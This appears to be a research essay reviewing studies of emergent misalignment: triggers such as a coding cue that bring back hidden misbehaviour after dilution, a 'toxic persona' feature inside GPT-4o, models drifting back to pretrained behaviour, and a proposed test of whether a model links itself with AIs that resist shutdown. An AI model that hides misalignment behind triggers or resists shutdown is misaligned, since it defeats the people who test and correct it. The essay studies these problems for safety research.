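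Later training on helpful examples worked much better than dilution. After 10,000 such examples, the misalignment rate with the coding cue was 0.41 percent, roughly ten times the rate without it. So there is strong evidence that dilution conceals misalignment, but fairly weak evidence that later training does. Even a low rate can matter at scale. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Evans told Qureshi (2026) that if a billion people use ChatGPT every month, really misaligned behaviour in one case in a thousand would affect many of them.

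The added instructions removed most misalignment on ordinary prompts, but the misalignment returned under some harmless instructions that resembled the added ones. Training a model on its own answers, or including written reasoning, made this less likely but didn't reliably prevent it. O'Brien and colleagues compared their invented research mode with this same remedy, as the simpler alternative, so both methods may look more effective than they are if the tests didn't include similar instructions.

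Adding good stories to a corpus full of frightening ones is also a form of dilution. GPT-4o apparently learned to behave badly when the subject was the sea because that subject distinguished the harmful recipes from the rest. If the good stories are all gentle and the frightening ones all tense, a model could similarly learn to behave well only in gentle situations. This prediction extrapolates from fine-tuning on answers to pretraining on text, but developers could guard against this risk with little effort by writing tense stories in which the AI behaves well.

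### A persona inside GPT-4o

A measure taken inside the model might catch what these tests miss. OpenAI researchers found a candidate in 2025. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal state into a small number of active features chosen from a very large set. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice, and ranked 2.1 million features by

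average activity after training − average activity before

The researchers then adjusted the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, one at a time. Increasing the feature with the strongest effect, which they called the toxic persona, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the badly trained models. This shows that the feature affects behaviour, which a probe's result cannot show.

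The increase in this one feature perfectly separated the study's misaligned models from the aligned ones. It also gave early warning, because the feature became clearly more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad and the behavioural test still detected no misalignment. Misaligned behaviour appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code.

In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the examples of documents that activated the feature most strongly are all about humans: a German pilot joking about strafing civilians, a schemer in fan fiction and a man boasting about seducing women. If bad training brings out this character, removing stories about evil robots would leave most of its source material in place. This somewhat supports the prediction that filtering will work less well than adding good examples.

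The feature is a limited measure of a self-model. The researchers found it by comparing models whose bad behaviour they already knew about, after brief training that left most of the model unchanged. Low activity shows only that one bad persona is inactive, not that the assistant has taken on the character in the stories. Detecting that character would need a separate feature.

### The pull of pretraining

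A change that goes deep should also survive further training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, because it involved so much more text. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. In their theory, when new training disturbs a model,

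size of dataset × loss of fit to that dataset

is about the same for each earlier dataset. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as much.

In one experiment, researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each on another's answers. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers, which moved it back towards the pretrained model, gave a lower training loss than the reverse in every comparison across three Llama models and three datasets. This may partly be because the earlier versions' answers were more predictable.

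In another experiment, they trained models on up to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers deteriorated faster at first, and then the decline levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining, but the largest model in that comparison had only 7 billion parameters.

If the theory is right, it is a reason to put the stories in pretraining, where the pull back towards pretrained behaviour would reinforce them. But training on unsafe answers pushes a model towards bad behaviour whatever it learned first, so the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary later training. The harmless fine-tuning in *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, produced no clear return to pretrained behaviour.

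### The missing clustering test

Gonen and Goldberg showed that words still clustered by their original gender bias after debiasing. No one appears to have published an equivalent test of how a model sees itself, or to have probed the models that *Alignment Pretraining* released. Those models would suit such a test well because they differ mainly in the text about AI they were trained on.

A direct copy of the clustering test would begin with about 1,000 short openings, such as "The engineer scheduled the system's shutdown for noon". They would avoid words like "honest" and "deceive", as well as the situations in the synthetic documents. The model trained on ordinary text would give each opening a lean:

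log P(the AI resists) − log P(the AI cooperates)

Researchers would then take the openings that leaned most strongly in each direction, record how the model trained on good examples represents them, and sort those representations into two clusters without using labels. If the clusters still matched the old leans far more often than the 50 percent expected by chance, the old associations would remain in the model.

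That alone wouldn't show a failure, because a model can know that AIs in fiction resist shutdown without resisting it. The test also has to locate the assistant. For each situation, researchers could record the model's internal state when the character is a treacherous AI (t), a trustworthy AI (g) and the assistant itself (a), and calculate

cos(a, t) − cos(a, g)

A positive number would mean that the assistant is closer to the treacherous AI. If the stories changed only how the model describes itself, the number should fall when a user asks the model about its values but stay much the same while it works on a task. If they changed the self-model more deeply, the number should fall in both cases.

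The comparison would need a control model trained on the same amount of neutral text about AI. Researchers should repeat it after giving the models identical post-training. They should also remove the difference between t and g from the assistant's state, separately remove a random direction, and see which removal changes its conduct. The released models are too small for realistic work with tools, so the removal test would be more informative on a larger model with a real opportunity to cheat.
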